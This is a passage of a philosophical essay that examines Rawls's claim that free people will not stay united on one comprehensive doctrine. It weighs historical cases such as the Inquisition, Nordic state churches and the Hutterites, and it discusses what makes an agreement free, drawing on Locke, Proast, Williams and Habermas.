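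Lister takes up a puzzle from a footnote in Rawls, who could not understand why no earlier liberal had worked out political liberalism, since it seemed so natural once one accepted reasonable pluralism. Lister suggests that earlier liberals accepted reasonable disagreement only within theology. His best example is Pierre Bayle, a French Protestant philosopher who defended toleration in the 1680s. Bayle pointed out that people as children believe whatever adults tell them, that bodily sensations and worldly cares constantly distract them, and that habit and education shape their minds before they can examine anything. This is not far from Rawls's burdens of judgment. But Bayle also thought that Scripture's obscurities hardly affected its moral teaching, which had remained much easier for people to understand.

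If Bayle was right about morality, free people might disagree forever about the Trinity and still come to agree about how to live. He may well have been wrong, since he was writing for fellow Christians and could have mistaken what they had all learned as children for something any reasonable person would see. Still, he had thought about religious disagreement as carefully as anyone of his time, and he did not conclude that people would disagree in the same way about morality.

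The Harvard philosopher Burton Dreben told an audience that Rawls's view had "never been said before in the history of philosophy". Morton disagrees, because Friedrich Nietzsche and others had already attacked the idea that reason can bring everyone to the same conclusions. On either account, the expectation of endless reasonable disagreement about morality is fairly recent, so modern people cannot simply have inferred it from their long experience of religious division.

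### Whether "reasonable" makes the conclusion trivial

Critics have suspected that Rawls's conclusion follows from his definitions. In the ordinary sense, which Larmore also uses, reasonable people think and talk in good faith and apply their general powers of reason as well as they can. Rawls's definition also requires them to live by fair terms and accept the burdens of judgment. He classed a comprehensive doctrine as unreasonable if it cannot support a democracy with equal basic liberties, giving the divine right of monarchs as an example.

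Rawls's definition of a reasonable person includes accepting reasonable pluralism, so it is trivial that every reasonable person accepts it. Rawls discussed people who reject it, whom he called "rationalist believers". They hold that reason can fully establish their religion, so everyone who thought clearly enough would share it. As Lister points out, Rawls admitted that a political liberal has to tell these believers they are mistaken about what reason can establish, though not that their religion is false.

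Rawls's definition of reasonable people guarantees that they would tolerate disagreement, but not that they will in fact disagree. The citizens of a country could all be Quakers who treat each other fairly and accept that a conscientious person could have become a Catholic instead. They would be reasonable in Rawls's sense and would tolerate a Catholic neighbour, yet they would all share one comprehensive doctrine.

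Lister argues that the ordinary sense of "reasonable" has to come first. If a doctrine counted as reasonable merely because it accepted a political conception of justice, Rawls would have had no problem to solve. His problem arises because people who reason honestly with one another still disagree about religion, philosophy and morality. With "reasonable" in its ordinary sense, the third premise is a prediction about what honest reasoners will do, and evidence could refute it.

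The definition of "comprehensive" could also make the claim trivial. In *Reasonable Pluralism and the Domain of the Political*, Gaus considers defining political matters as those on which human reason converges and nonpolitical matters as those on which it leads people to different reasonable conclusions. Free people would then disagree about nonpolitical matters by definition. Any question they came to agree on would no longer count as nonpolitical, so no amount of agreement could count against Rawls. To keep the fact of oppression as a prediction about what people will do, one has to define comprehensive questions by their subject, as Rawls usually did, and then see whether people agree about them.

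Another worry is about what a person must believe to accept the burdens of judgment. *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism* argues that these burdens can support liberal principles only if they include fallibilism, the view that anyone may be mistaken about the good, and a commitment to critical reflection. The philosopher Will Kymlicka defends a liberalism with these commitments, which Rawls would have called comprehensive. Lister partly agrees. Rawls denied that his account should make people hesitant about their own beliefs, but Lister replies that obstacles to judgment are obstacles to understanding, so recognizing them must make a person less certain.

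If this criticism is correct, Rawls relied on part of a comprehensive doctrine to explain why no such doctrine can win everyone's free agreement. That would weaken his claim to have found neutral ground between doctrines. It would do little to weaken his prediction that free reasoning ends in disagreement, since people who don't believe they could be wrong are, if anything, harder to bring into agreement.

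### Mill and Peirce on free agreement

John Stuart Mill, whose liberalism Rawls thought could not unite a free society for long, expected free discussion to narrow disagreement. In the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that as mankind improves, the number of doctrines that nobody disputes or doubts "will be constantly on the increase". He thought human well-being could almost be measured by the number and importance of these settled truths. Mill considered this narrowing of opinion inevitable and indispensable, and it did not depend on coercion. But he thought diversity of opinion would remain useful until mankind reached a stage of intellectual advancement that seemed "at an incalculable distance".

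Mill acknowledged that the freest discussion often makes sectarian feeling worse, because each side rejects a truth more violently when its opponents point it out. He expected the benefit to go to calmer bystanders who hear both sides. Larmore's controversies and Mill's growing agreement could therefore happen at the same time, if the people arguing become more fixed in their views while those listening gradually make up their minds.

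Mill also thought that agreement can weaken people's understanding of a truth. Someone who never has to explain it to an opponent, or defend it against one, stops understanding the grounds for it and eventually its meaning, and holds it as a "dead dogma". Mill did not think this loss outweighed the benefit of everyone recognizing the truth, but he considered it serious enough to need a remedy. He wanted teachers to find a way to make the difficulties of a question as vivid to a student as a real opponent would, as Socrates had done in Plato's dialogues.

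Rawls could have used this part of Mill's account against the rest of it. Mill observed elsewhere in the chapter that beliefs held without conviction tend to give way before "the slightest semblance of an argument". A generation that reached agreement through argument would understand it well, but their grandchildren, who had inherited it, might give it up when they first met a clever critic. Free agreement would then weaken itself, unless Mill's teachers were very good at arguing the opposing side.

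The American pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce explained how agreement might come about without force. In "The Fixation of Belief" (1877), he described doubt as an irritation that people struggle to end, and compared four ways of ending it. People may cling to what they already believe, but this is hard to keep up once they notice that others think differently. An institution may settle their beliefs by teaching correct doctrines to the young and preventing anyone from expressing contrary ones. People may believe whatever seems agreeable to reason. Or they may investigate, letting their beliefs be determined by something their thinking doesn't affect.

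Peirce's account of settling belief by authority closely anticipates the fact of oppression. He wrote that cruelties always accompany this method, and that massacres had proved an effective way to produce agreement in a country. He also thought the method could never wholly succeed, because no institution can regulate opinion on every subject. Some people, he argued, will notice that other nations and ages have held different doctrines, and that they hold their own only by accident of birth.

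Investigation, by contrast, can bring people to agree without anyone forcing them to, because they all test their beliefs against the same world. Peirce thought that anyone with enough experience who reasoned enough about it would reach the one true conclusion. Twentieth-century geologists behaved roughly as he predicted.

Whether moral questions work like this depends on whether anything outside people's opinions can correct a moral mistake. Peirce's examples of believing what seems agreeable to reason were mostly systems of metaphysics, and he compared their history to changes of taste, which never settle. If morality resembles those systems, Peirce's essay supports Rawls. Someone who thinks people can learn about the good from experience, for instance by learning what it is like to suffer, has more reason to expect agreement. But she would still have to explain how experience could settle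 a question like the father's choice between his daughter and strangers, when he already knows what each option would do.

Peirce thought that authority, rather than investigation, would always govern what most people believe. Where the law left speech free, he expected respectable society to secure uniformity of opinion by "a moral terrorism". If he was right, the fifth premise is false, because neighbours can suppress disagreement across a whole society without the state's help.

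### Morton's attempt to reconcile the two views

Peirce strengthened his prediction in 1878, writing that it is unphilosophical to suppose that any question with a clear meaning would remain unsolved if people investigated it far enough. Talisse and Aikin consider this attitude essential to pragmatism. They object that someone who regards moral disagreement as permanent blocks the road of inquiry by giving people a reason to stop looking for an answer.

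Morton accepts both pragmatism and Rawls's pluralism, and denies that they conflict. In his view, Rawls's pluralist thinks that the burdens of judgment make some disagreements about value irresolvable, but she need not claim to know which ones, so she has every reason to try to resolve each new dispute. She can also adopt Peirce's supposition as a working assumption without believing it. Similarly, a detective may treat every case as solvable so that he doesn't give up too early, while knowing that he will retire with some unsolved.

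So a follower of Rawls could take part in the long reflection in good faith, working towards agreement on each question without expecting agreement on everything. But Morton also argues that it is unrealistic to hope for society-wide agreement on a comprehensive doctrine, and this part of his case is weaker. He says that a pluralist doubts such agreement in the same sense that she doubts gods, ghosts and witches. He bases this on naturalism, arguing that once people stop thinking of reason as a quasi-divine light, they have no guarantee that it will lead everyone to the same conclusions.

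The lack of a guarantee shows only that people might not agree. Morton rightly concludes no more than that people could fail to agree while all remaining reasonable. The fact of oppression requires a stronger claim, because a state would need force to keep people united only if they would otherwise disagree. To show that they would, Morton needs something like the steady supply of new dissenters in the model above, and the size of that supply remains an empirical question.

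### People who reason badly

Rawls's argument is about people who reason well, but free institutions also protect those who reason badly. The political philosopher Aaron Ancell argued in 2019 that unreasonable moral and political views will always have widespread support in a liberal society, and he called this the fact of unreasonable pluralism. Political liberals tend to assume that such views would be marginal in a just society. Ancell argues that this violates their own standards of realism. They don't assume away reasonable disagreement, because free societies predictably produce it, but free societies just as predictably produce people who want to deny their neighbours equal rights.

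If Ancell is right, disagreement may last even without the burdens of judgment. Suppose better evidence and longer debate eventually brought every careful and honest person to the same view of the good. Careless people, and people with something to gain from a different view, would still be free to reject it and to raise their children to do the same.

Ancell's argument is at least as serious a problem for Rawls, whose alternative to a shared doctrine was an overlapping consensus among reasonable ones. Ancell thinks that such a consensus cannot keep a society stable if unreasonable views are widespread. Rawls himself warned that harmony between doctrines depends on a healthy public culture, and that citizens could easily become bitter if they stopped seeing the point of justifying laws to one another in terms they could share. Free people might therefore fail to maintain even the limited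 agreement that he thought was possible without oppression.

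## Whether history supports the claim

One clear case of a whole society sharing a single comprehensive doctrine for several generations under free institutions would refute the fact of oppression. Rawls gave no figures, but a fair test might require nine-tenths of the population to share the doctrine for 75 years, or about three generations. Neither a monastery nor a country whose people agreed only that slavery is wrong would qualify.

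The best evidence on the claim comes from what happened to once-united groups when enforcement stopped. Ordinary diversity does little to confirm it. Religious disagreement among Americans is evidence for reasonable pluralism, but it doesn't show what would be needed to keep people in agreement once they had reached it.

### The Inquisition

Rawls's main example is medieval Catholicism. In a footnote to *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he dates Christian persecution from the emperor Constantine's reign in the fourth century. From then on, Christians punished heresy and tried to eliminate it by war, as in the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched in the early thirteenth century against the Albigensians of southern France. Pope Gregory IX then set up the Inquisition, which was still active during the Wars of Religion. Rawls stresses that this required the coercive power of the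 state. He calls persecuting zeal "the great curse of the Christian religion" and says Luther and Calvin had it too.

The Inquisition, which Gregory founded in the 1230s, was only a new kind of court. According to Catholic Answers, an American Catholic organisation, church and civil authorities had already suppressed heresy for as long as there had been a Christian society. So although most of western Europe had been Catholic for centuries before the Inquisition, this does not show that Catholics had stayed united without suppression.

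Southern France provides the best evidence that suppression made a difference. Local lords there tolerated and sometimes protected preachers whom the Church considered heretics, and the preachers won a considerable following. Rulers later turned to suppressing them, and after twenty years of crusade and about a century of inquisitors, hardly any were left. Historians dispute how organised these heretics were, but the outline of events fits Rawls's claim.

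Pressure to suppress heresy sometimes came from the public. At Soissons in 1114, a crowd that feared the clergy would be too lenient dragged suspected heretics out of prison and burned them. Ordinary believers often regarded heresy as a danger to everyone, so some of the force that kept medieval Europe Catholic came from neighbours rather than the state.

Generalising from medieval Catholics to people with other doctrines is harder. Beiner, in *John Rawls's Genealogy of Liberalism*, describes how Rawls distinguished medieval Christianity from the civic religion of the ancient Greeks. Medieval Christianity promised salvation, required belief in a creed, gave authority to priests and aimed to convert the world, whereas Greek religion mainly involved taking part in the city's rites. A king who thinks heretics lead his subjects to hell has a reason to silence them that a follower of Mill does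 not. Catholic beliefs about heresy may therefore have contributed as much to the Inquisition as the difficulty of keeping people in agreement did.

Rawls extended his claim to secular doctrines without giving a historical example, though the Soviet Union is an obvious one. Its government closed churches, shot priests and taught atheism in schools. Yet in the 1937 census, after almost twenty years of this, more than half of adults said they believed in God. So a state can enforce a secular doctrine as brutally as a religious one and still fail to unite people around it. But Soviet leaders, like medieval popes, had doctrinal reasons for suppressing their rivals, so their example is also poor evidence about a society of Kantians.

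### Massachusetts and Pennsylvania

The Puritans who founded the Massachusetts Bay Colony in 1630 are a closer parallel to a civilization that has already agreed. Many of them had crossed an ocean to live by a doctrine they shared. By 1637, the colony's court had banished Roger Williams and Anne Hutchinson for their religious opinions. Between 1659 and 1661, it hanged four Quakers who kept coming back to preach. Within a decade of founding the colony, people who had agreed at the start were using force to protect their agreement, as Rawls would have predicted.

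Rawls himself used Pennsylvania, which had no established church, as an example. In 1784, the politician Patrick Henry wanted Virginia to provide for teachers of Christianity, arguing that Christian knowledge restrains vice and keeps the peace. James Madison, later president, replied that society could be orderly without an established religion. Rawls notes that Madison knew how well Pennsylvania was doing, and that he and William Bradford, a Pennsylvanian he had met at college, had praised its freedom in their letters to each other.

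Madison argued that a society can hold together without sharing a doctrine. That does not show that sharing one requires force, and Pennsylvania is only weak evidence that it does. The Quakers who founded the colony refused to impose their faith, and they were a minority well before the American Revolution. But this was largely because people of other faiths moved there, not because Quakers changed their minds.

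Rawls also cited Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who toured the United States in 1831. Tocqueville reported that the Catholic priests he met all attributed religion's quiet influence over Americans mainly to the separation of church and state. He thought that a religion allied with a government inherits the government's enemies, and he blamed this alliance for the decline of Christianity in Europe. Rawls accepted this view and used it to explain how people with different doctrines can live in peace.

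Tocqueville's view also creates a difficulty for Rawls. If state support makes people resent a religion, then force can weaken the agreement it is meant to maintain, and a doctrine that never relied on force might keep its followers longer than Rawls expected. Still, the Americans Tocqueville described belonged to many rival denominations. Religion in general was strong among them, but no single version of it had everyone's assent.

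### Lutheran countries after the dissent laws

Sweden, Norway and Finland come closest to a counterexample, because their people were united in one church before they were free to leave it.

The Swedish government worked hard to keep them there. In 1726, it banned religious meetings outside the Lutheran state church, except for family prayers, to stop the spread of Pietism, a movement that emphasised personal faith. Until 1809, the law also required Swedes to go to church. When a few Swedes founded a Baptist congregation in 1848, the authorities exiled its leader, F. O. Nilsson, and fined or jailed others. As Rawls would expect, new forms of belief kept appearing even in a country where almost everyone had the same religious upbringing.

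Sweden's parliament and king then dismantled the system in stages. They repealed the ban on meetings in 1858. From 1860, Swedes could leave the state church if they joined another approved denomination, and from 1951 they could leave without joining another. Norway ended a similar ban in 1842 and let other Christian denominations organise in 1845. Finland kept the Swedish ban until 1870, and from 1923 its citizens could leave the church without joining another religion.

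For a long time, hardly anyone left the Lutheran church. About 98 percent of Finns were Lutheran in 1900. According to Statistics Finland's *Religious affiliation of the population*, the figure was still 95.0 percent in 1950 and 90.3 percent in 1980. The share therefore stayed above 90 percent for 110 years after the ban on meetings ended in 1870, and for 57 years after people became free in 1923 to leave without joining another religious body. By church membership alone, Finland passes the test if one counts from 1870 and narrowly misses it if one counts from 1923.

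Since then, the agreement has been breaking up, and the governments of Finland, Norway and Sweden haven't tried to force people back. Statistics Finland's population table for 2025 shows that 36 percent of the population belongs to no religious community and 63 percent belongs to a Christian one, Lutheran or otherwise. Statistics Norway's *Church of Norway* reports that the church's share of the population fell from 72.7 percent in 2015 to 61.7 percent in 2024. In Sweden, only a little over half the population still belongs to the former state church.

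Swedish records also give some idea of the rates of leaving and joining that determine the share of dissenters in the earlier model. Svenska kyrkan, the Church of Sweden, counts people who left and people over twelve who joined. In 1975, 0.1 percent of members left and 0.5 percent of non-members joined. If those rates had continued, about a sixth of Swedes would eventually have been outside the church. In 1978, 0.4 percent of members left and the rate of joining was the same. Those rates would eventually have put 44 percent outside. The calculation leaves out births, deaths and immigration, and the published rates are rounded, so neither result is a forecast. But they illustrate how near-unanimity can depend on whether three more members in a thousand leave each year.

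Membership is a poor measure of belief, however. In 1918, when nearly every Finn was a Lutheran, socialists and conservatives fought a civil war that killed more than 30,000 people. In the election of 1958, an alliance led by communists won more seats than any other party, although more than 90% of the population belonged to the church. Parents had enrolled most members as babies, so people could stay for life without deciding to. A defender of Rawls could reasonably deny that all these people shared one view of what is valuable in life.

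But the defender must then judge the Middle Ages by the same standard. Most medieval peasants could not write and left no account of their beliefs. If belonging to the church in Helsinki in 1950 doesn't count as agreement, neither does going to Mass in Toulouse in 1350, and Rawls loses his main example of a society united by force. If outward conformity does count, Finland is very nearly an exception to his claim. Either way, outward conformity can last for about a century after the state stops punishing dissent, much longer than a reader of Rawls might expect.

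### The Hutterites

Some smaller groups have maintained a much more demanding agreement. The Hutterites are Anabaptist Christians who live in farming colonies in Canada and the northern United States and own their property in common. Their faith shapes their work, clothes, worship and marriages, so it is a comprehensive doctrine. They have kept it in North America for about 150 years. No state has enforced it, and several have tried to destroy it, starting in 1536 when the Austrian authorities burned their early leader Jakob Hutter at the stake.

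Hutterites can leave their colonies, and from the beginning many chose not to live in one. Of the roughly 1,250 who came to the Dakota Territory in the 1870s, about a third settled in colonies and the rest took up private farms. The colonies then grew from about 400 people in 1880 to more than 8,000 in 1950, almost entirely through births, since married women had about ten children each. At that rate, half the children could have left in every generation, and each couple would still have had about five children in the colony. Far fewer than half did leave, but a group with that birth rate can lose many dissenters and still grow.

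A Hutterite colony stays united partly because people who stop believing leave. Counted as a single society, all the descendants of the 1870s immigrants would include Mennonites, members of other churches and people with no religion, and would probably be about as divided as the rest of the region. A civilization could not stay united this way because its dissenters would have nowhere to go, so the Hutterites are not a counterexample to the claim.

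Leaving can also be expensive. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against former members of a Manitoba colony who had joined another church, been expelled and asked for a share of the colony's property. The law did not punish them for their beliefs, but the court upheld an arrangement under which they left with nothing. Even if the state is not oppressing the people who stay under such conditions, they may not be agreeing freely.

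Even so, Hutterite children have carried on a demanding doctrine for several generations without the police making them, helped by a close upbringing and a good deal of separation from outsiders. Their example rules out one simple argument for Rawls's position, that such a doctrine can't last that long unless the police enforce it. But there is no historical example of a whole modern society keeping a demanding doctrine without that enforcement.

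### Polygamy and slavery

Force can also change what people believe and then become unnecessary. In the nineteenth century, the Mormon Church taught that God approved of men having several wives. Congress outlawed polygamy in the territories in 1862. In the 1880s, federal courts sent more than a thousand Mormons to prison, and in 1887 Congress dissolved the church's legal corporation and authorised the government to seize much of its property. In 1890, the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, told members to stop entering polygamous marriages. Forethought's essay notes that the revelation behind this instruction was conveniently timed, and that most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

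The pressure has since eased. In 2020, Utah reduced polygamy between consenting adults to an offence on the level of a traffic ticket, but the church's members did not take it up again. From 1904 the church had expelled people who entered new plural marriages, and some of them formed sects that still practise polygamy. Like the Hutterites, the main church is united partly because those who disagreed no longer belong to it.

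The Mormon case does not test the fact of oppression directly, because Mormons were a minority in a larger country and gave up one practice rather than adopting a whole new doctrine. But it raises a doubt about Rawls's word "maintained". He seems to have assumed that a state that unites people by force must go on using force. In Utah, about thirty years of prosecution changed what the church taught, and Mormon parents then passed on the new teaching because they believed it. If the same can happen with a comprehensive doctrine, a society might need oppression only for a generation or two. The agreement would hardly be free, but it would be more durable than Rawls expected.

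Argument and force both contributed to the now almost universal condemnation of slavery. Quakers and Mennonites in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery in 1688. A century later, hundreds of thousands of Britons signed petitions against the slave trade, which Parliament abolished in 1807. Britain then used its power to make other countries follow. The Royal Navy captured slave ships for decades, and in 1850 it entered Brazilian harbours to do so, shortly before Brazil finally suppressed the trade. In the United States, it took a civil war to free most enslaved people.

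When the force against slavery was relaxed, the results were mixed. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, and Napoleon restored it in 1802. After federal troops stopped protecting Reconstruction governments in the American South in 1877, white politicians took the vote away from most black citizens, and states leased prisoners to mines and plantations. But no state made slavery legal again. In the twentieth century, the German and Soviet governments forced millions of people to work in camps but did not openly defend slavery. People returned to something like slavery more readily than to the belief that it was right.

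Christians, Muslims and atheists condemn slavery for different reasons, so their agreement is closer to an overlapping consensus than to a shared comprehensive doctrine. People who hope for a wider moral convergence can take some encouragement from this agreement, since argument persuaded the first abolitionists and their views later spread across the world. But the British navy and the Union army used force against the slave trade and slavery, and nobody knows how far abolitionist views would have spread without it.

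### How far the evidence extends

Free institutions are too recent for a long test. Swedes have been able to leave the state church without joining another religious community only since 1951, barely the three generations the test requires. Even on the generous count, Finland's near-unanimity lasted about a hundredth of the 10,000 years MacAskill imagined for the long reflection.

The societies that have been free the longest are also an unrepresentative sample. Many of them adopted religious freedom because their people were already divided and tired of fighting, so their histories cannot show whether a united people would stay united once free. The Nordic countries began united, and their agreement lasted a long time. Someone who looked only at countries like England and the United States would overestimate how quickly freedom breaks up an agreement.

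The cases are also not independent. Sweden ruled Finland until 1809 and Denmark ruled Norway until 1814, and the churches of all four countries have lost members over much the same period, probably for similar reasons. Suppose none of thirty free societies has stayed united on one doctrine. If one free society in ten could stay united, the chance of finding no example among thirty independent cases would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. That would be fairly good evidence that such societies are rarer than one in ten. But if the thirty are so similar that they amount to only five independent cases, the chance is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, and the lack of an example is not surprising.

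People have been wrong about a closely related generalisation before. As Beiner points out, Rawls granted that it was once reasonable to believe that a society needed a shared religious or moral doctrine to hold together. Europeans gave up that belief only after some countries had practised toleration successfully. Beiner therefore calls Rawls's liberalism backward-looking, because nobody could have worked it out before that experience. The fact of oppression, which helped to replace that belief, might also hold for every society so far yet fail for a kind that nobody has tried.

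How far the claim extends depends on why past agreements broke up. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly suggest in Forethought's essay that liberal values may have spread because industrial societies that held them did better economically. If so, those values might stop spreading once machines do the work and human labour is no longer worth anything. Disagreement may have equally temporary causes. People in the Nordic countries drifted away from the church while they moved to cities, got more education and met immigrants with other beliefs. If those changes explain the drift, a civilization that had already been through them might stay in agreement for longer.

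The break-up may instead have happened because children in a free society keep reconsidering what their parents taught them, and some reach different conclusions. This would still happen in a civilization with advanced AI, unless the technology also changed how children make up their minds. Past experience can't show whether it would, because the Finnish parishioners and Hutterite teenagers who reconsidered did so with the help of parents, friends, preachers and books, without an AI that could give them every argument for staying or leaving.

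## What makes an agreement free

In 1950, a Finn who had lost his faith could leave the Lutheran church without giving up much, but a Hutterite who had lost his would have to start again with nothing if he left the colony. Most Finns and most Hutterites stayed. Even if they all meant what they said in church, that would not show that they agreed freely.

An agreement can be unanimous, sincere and correct without being free. Suppose the headmaster of a remote boarding school beats every boy who doubts that slavery is wrong, and keeps all other opinions out of the library. By the time they leave, all the boys sincerely believe that slavery is wrong, and they are right. An agreement can also be free without being unanimous or correct. In 1930 most geologists wrongly rejected the idea that continents move, but nobody had forced them to. Of the three qualities, only sincerity is necessary for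 a free agreement, since people who merely recite the same words don't agree.

### Rawls's footnote on free agreement

In a footnote to his 1987 essay, Rawls took free and willing agreement to be agreement "endorsed by our considered convictions on due reflection", that is, agreement in reflective equilibrium. In *A Theory of Justice*, he had set aside judgments that people make when they are frightened or upset, or when they stand to gain from the answer. So a man who assents to a creed because a policeman is at his door has not agreed freely by this standard.

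The footnote leaves out how people acquired their convictions. Imagine a woman who grew up in a country where every school had taught the same doctrine for a century. She is calm, she has nothing to gain, and she has spent years fitting her principles and judgments together. She has read the main rival theories, as wide reflective equilibrium requires, and found them unconvincing. But her teachers also trained her sense of what makes an objection convincing. If they had taught the opposite doctrine, she might have reasoned just as carefully and come to believe it.

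No one forms their convictions without influence from others, such as parents or teachers, so a free agreement can't require that. But the footnote gives no way to distinguish an ordinary upbringing from the domination and manipulation that Rawls ruled out elsewhere.

### Locke, Proast and sincere belief

One might try to avoid the problem by arguing that force cannot produce real belief. The best-known version of this argument is in John Locke's *A Letter concerning Toleration* (1689), where he wrote that true religion exists to regulate people's lives, not for "the exercising of compulsive force". If force never produces belief, then anyone who sincerely believes something came to believe it freely, and sincerity would be enough to prove that the belief was free.

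Locke had written the work in Latin while living in the Dutch Republic, often in hiding. Vernon relates in *Locke on Toleration* that soon after the English translation came out, an Oxford chaplain named Jonas Proast attacked it in a pamphlet, *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider’d and Answer’d* (1690). Proast began by restating Locke's argument that there is only one true religion, that it can save only those who believe it, and that people come to believe it through reason and argument, not outward force. Force is therefore useless for saving souls, and nobody can have a right to use it for that purpose.

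Proast agreed that force cannot convince anyone by itself, but replied that it can make people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore, and so lead them to the truth "indirectly and at a distance". He thought most people take their religion from their education, from people they admire or from worldly advantage, and then dote on it as parents dote on unremarkable children. They study only their own side, so learning makes them more stubborn. He argued that gentle persuasion does not work on people who refuse to listen, so he proposed laying "Thorns and Briars" in their way.

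Proast wanted these penalties to be moderate. He opposed burning people, maiming them, taking their estates or starving them in prison, partly because he thought such cruelty made victims detest their persecutors' religion and led spectators to suppose that anyone who suffered so much must have good reasons. He declined to specify an exact amount of force, but thought it should be enough to make a person of ordinary good sense weigh the question carefully.

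Locke answered at great length in three more letters and left the last unfinished at his death. He claimed not to understand how force could do any service "at a distance", unless Proast meant by accident. Proast defended the phrase in *A Third Letter concerning Toleration* (1691). In *A third letter for toleration* (1692), Locke objected that the penalties would stop as soon as a person conformed to the national church. He wrote that professing a religion in words is the easiest thing to do and subduing the heart is the hardest.

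Proast argued that force can sometimes help to produce belief, and his case was stronger than Locke's. Mel'nikov, in *Jonas Proast*, calls his attack decisive, and Tate writes that Locke abandoned the argument that force cannot produce belief, though he had other arguments for toleration. The Mormons' change of mind about polygamy after years of prosecution also supports Proast.

So sincerity does not prove freedom. But a belief may still be free even if force played a part in its history. Suppose a magistrate fines a Quaker a shilling for each Anglican service he misses. The Quaker attends to save his money, hears a sermon that convinces him, and keeps attending after Parliament abolishes the fine. Similarly, the law makes a schoolboy sit in the classroom where he learns Pythagoras's theorem, but hardly anyone would call his belief in the theorem unfree.

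The important difference is that the magistrate fines a Quaker who has never considered the Anglican case but not an Anglican who has never considered the Quaker case. The penalties also stop once a person conforms, as Locke complained, which shows the same bias. A magistrate who only wanted people to think would have fined both men until each had heard the other out. A person who is forced to listen may still be free to make up his mind, but not if the force ends only when he reaches one particular conclusion.

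### Coercion, manipulation, domination and social pressure

There are subtler ways than fines to bring people to a conclusion. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac 2021) takes *coercion* in a narrow sense to cover violence, credible threats and other ways of making the consequences of refusal too severe to accept. In a broader sense, coercion also covers institutions that restrict some people's opportunities without anyone intending it. The narrow sense is clearer because it picks out cases in which someone deliberately penalizes disagreement.

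*Manipulation* affects how a person decides rather than the consequences of the decision. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence that exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making. A preacher would be manipulating a widower if he learned from the man's letters that he was loneliest on Sunday evenings and always called then. One objection is that some manipulation is open. A mother who tells her son not to worry about her, since she is used to spending Christmas alone, manipulates him even if he sees what she is doing. The philosopher Robert Noggle therefore defines manipulation as an attempt to lead someone into a mistake, such as feeling undeserved guilt. Hidden influence is the greater danger to agreement across a society, because people can't argue against something they haven't noticed.

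The political philosopher Philip Pettit defines *domination* as being subject to someone else's power to interfere in one's choices without any effective check, even if that power is never used. His standard example is a slave with a kind master. The slave may live as he pleases for years, but only as long as the master stays kind. People can be dominated in their opinions too. If one rich man supports every poet in a country, he dominates them even if he has never stopped supporting anyone over a poem, and they may well avoid subjects that could annoy him.

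*Social pressure* comes from many people at once, none of whom needs much power. Mill called it the tyranny of the prevailing opinion and feeling. He thought it could be worse than many kinds of political oppression because it "leaves fewer means of escape" and reaches further into the details of life. Employers can exert it by refusing to hire atheists, for example, and Mill thought people might as well be in prison as be unable to earn their bread. He also observed that social intolerance "kills no one, roots out no opinions" but induces people to disguise them. Sincere agreement may come a generation later, once children have grown up hearing only one opinion.

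### Williams on acceptance that power produces

The English philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a test for detecting agreement produced by power in his essay "Realism and Moralism in Political Theory" (reprinted in Goodin and Pettit's *Contemporary Political Philosophy*). Williams argued that a state owes a justification to everyone over whom it claims authority, because the power to coerce people does not justify its own use. But coercive power can also drill people into accepting the justification. According to what Williams called the *critical theory principle*, their acceptance does not count if it was produced by the power being justified. He admitted that it is hard to decide what "produced by" means.

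Newey's *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* takes Williams to be asking whether people would still have accepted their rulers if they had not been subject to force. Williams can also be read as asking, as he had in an earlier book, whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it.

Suppose some peasants believe that their landlords rule them justly, because the village priests have always taught this. The peasants then notice that the priests owe their authority and comfort to the social order they defend, and would probably teach the same thing even if the landlords' rule were unjust. The peasants now have no reason left to believe what the priests told them. A girl who realizes that she believes in Australia only because of her geography teacher has more reason to keep her belief, because teachers have no obvious reason to say that Australia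 exists unless it does.

The two readings give different results for the fined Quaker. He would not have become an Anglican without the fine, so on Newey's reading his acceptance doesn't count. But he already knows about the fine and may answer that the sermon was convincing all the same, and then his belief survives Williams's earlier question. That question seems fairer to the Quaker, since a person can come to a sound belief by a bad route. He has to answer it using other beliefs, though, and the same power may have shaped those too. Williams recognized this problem. If people judge by everything they now believe, nearly any belief will survive, but if an outsider judges for them, the test adds nothing to the outsider's own disagreement. He suggested that people start from their present beliefs and criticize them step by step.

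Aytac objects that Williams's principle rules out some acceptance that involves no domination. He draws on psychological research into social identity to argue that people may accept a state's justification because they identify with its power over others. For example, a citizen of an empire may think her government legitimate largely because she is proud of how its navy frightens foreigners. The state's coercive power has helped to produce her acceptance, yet nobody has threatened or indoctrinated her. Aytac would revise the principle to rule out only acceptance that rests on domination.

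His objection is about the legitimacy of states, but it also applies to free agreement. The proud citizen has a poor reason for her belief, and she might be embarrassed to discover it. But people often reach conclusions for poor reasons without anyone making them do so. A belief that fails Williams's test is therefore suspect, and one has to find out whether somebody's power over the believer caused it.

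### Habermas on the better argument

Williams looked for defects in how people came to agree, whereas the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) described agreement without those defects. In *Communicative Ethics* (1998), an extract from his book *The Inclusion of the Other*, Habermas holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept it as a participant in a discussion. His more exact principle for moral norms is that everyone concerned must be able to accept, jointly and without coercion, the foreseeable effects on each person's interests and values if everyone followed the norm.

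The discussion must be open to anyone who could make a relevant contribution, and everyone must have an equal chance to speak. Participants must mean what they say. Only "the unforced force of the better argument" may determine whether they say yes or no, and nobody can give that answer on another person's behalf. Habermas distinguishes the resulting agreement from a contract, which each party signs for what he gets out of it. Two countries that sign a fishing treaty have a contract. They would have an agreement in Habermas's sense if both had become convinced that the quotas were fair.

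Habermas did not expect such discussions to produce a shared view of the good life. He imagined people who have lost their common religion and try to work out a new ethical outlook together. He thought that this attempt "is doomed to failure" because people in a modern society live so differently, and that they could agree only on norms that are equally in everyone's interest. On this point he was close to Rawls. Someone who hopes that all humanity will freely agree on what is good can adopt Habermas's conditions, but cannot cite him to support the claim that they would produce such an agreement.

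Habermas claimed that speakers commit themselves to his rules of discussion simply by using language. He argued that the basic use of language is to reach understanding, and that people who use it to get their way depend on that basic use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, most commentators agree that he failed to prove this claim. His rules may still be good ones, but a person who rejects them is not necessarily contradicting herself.

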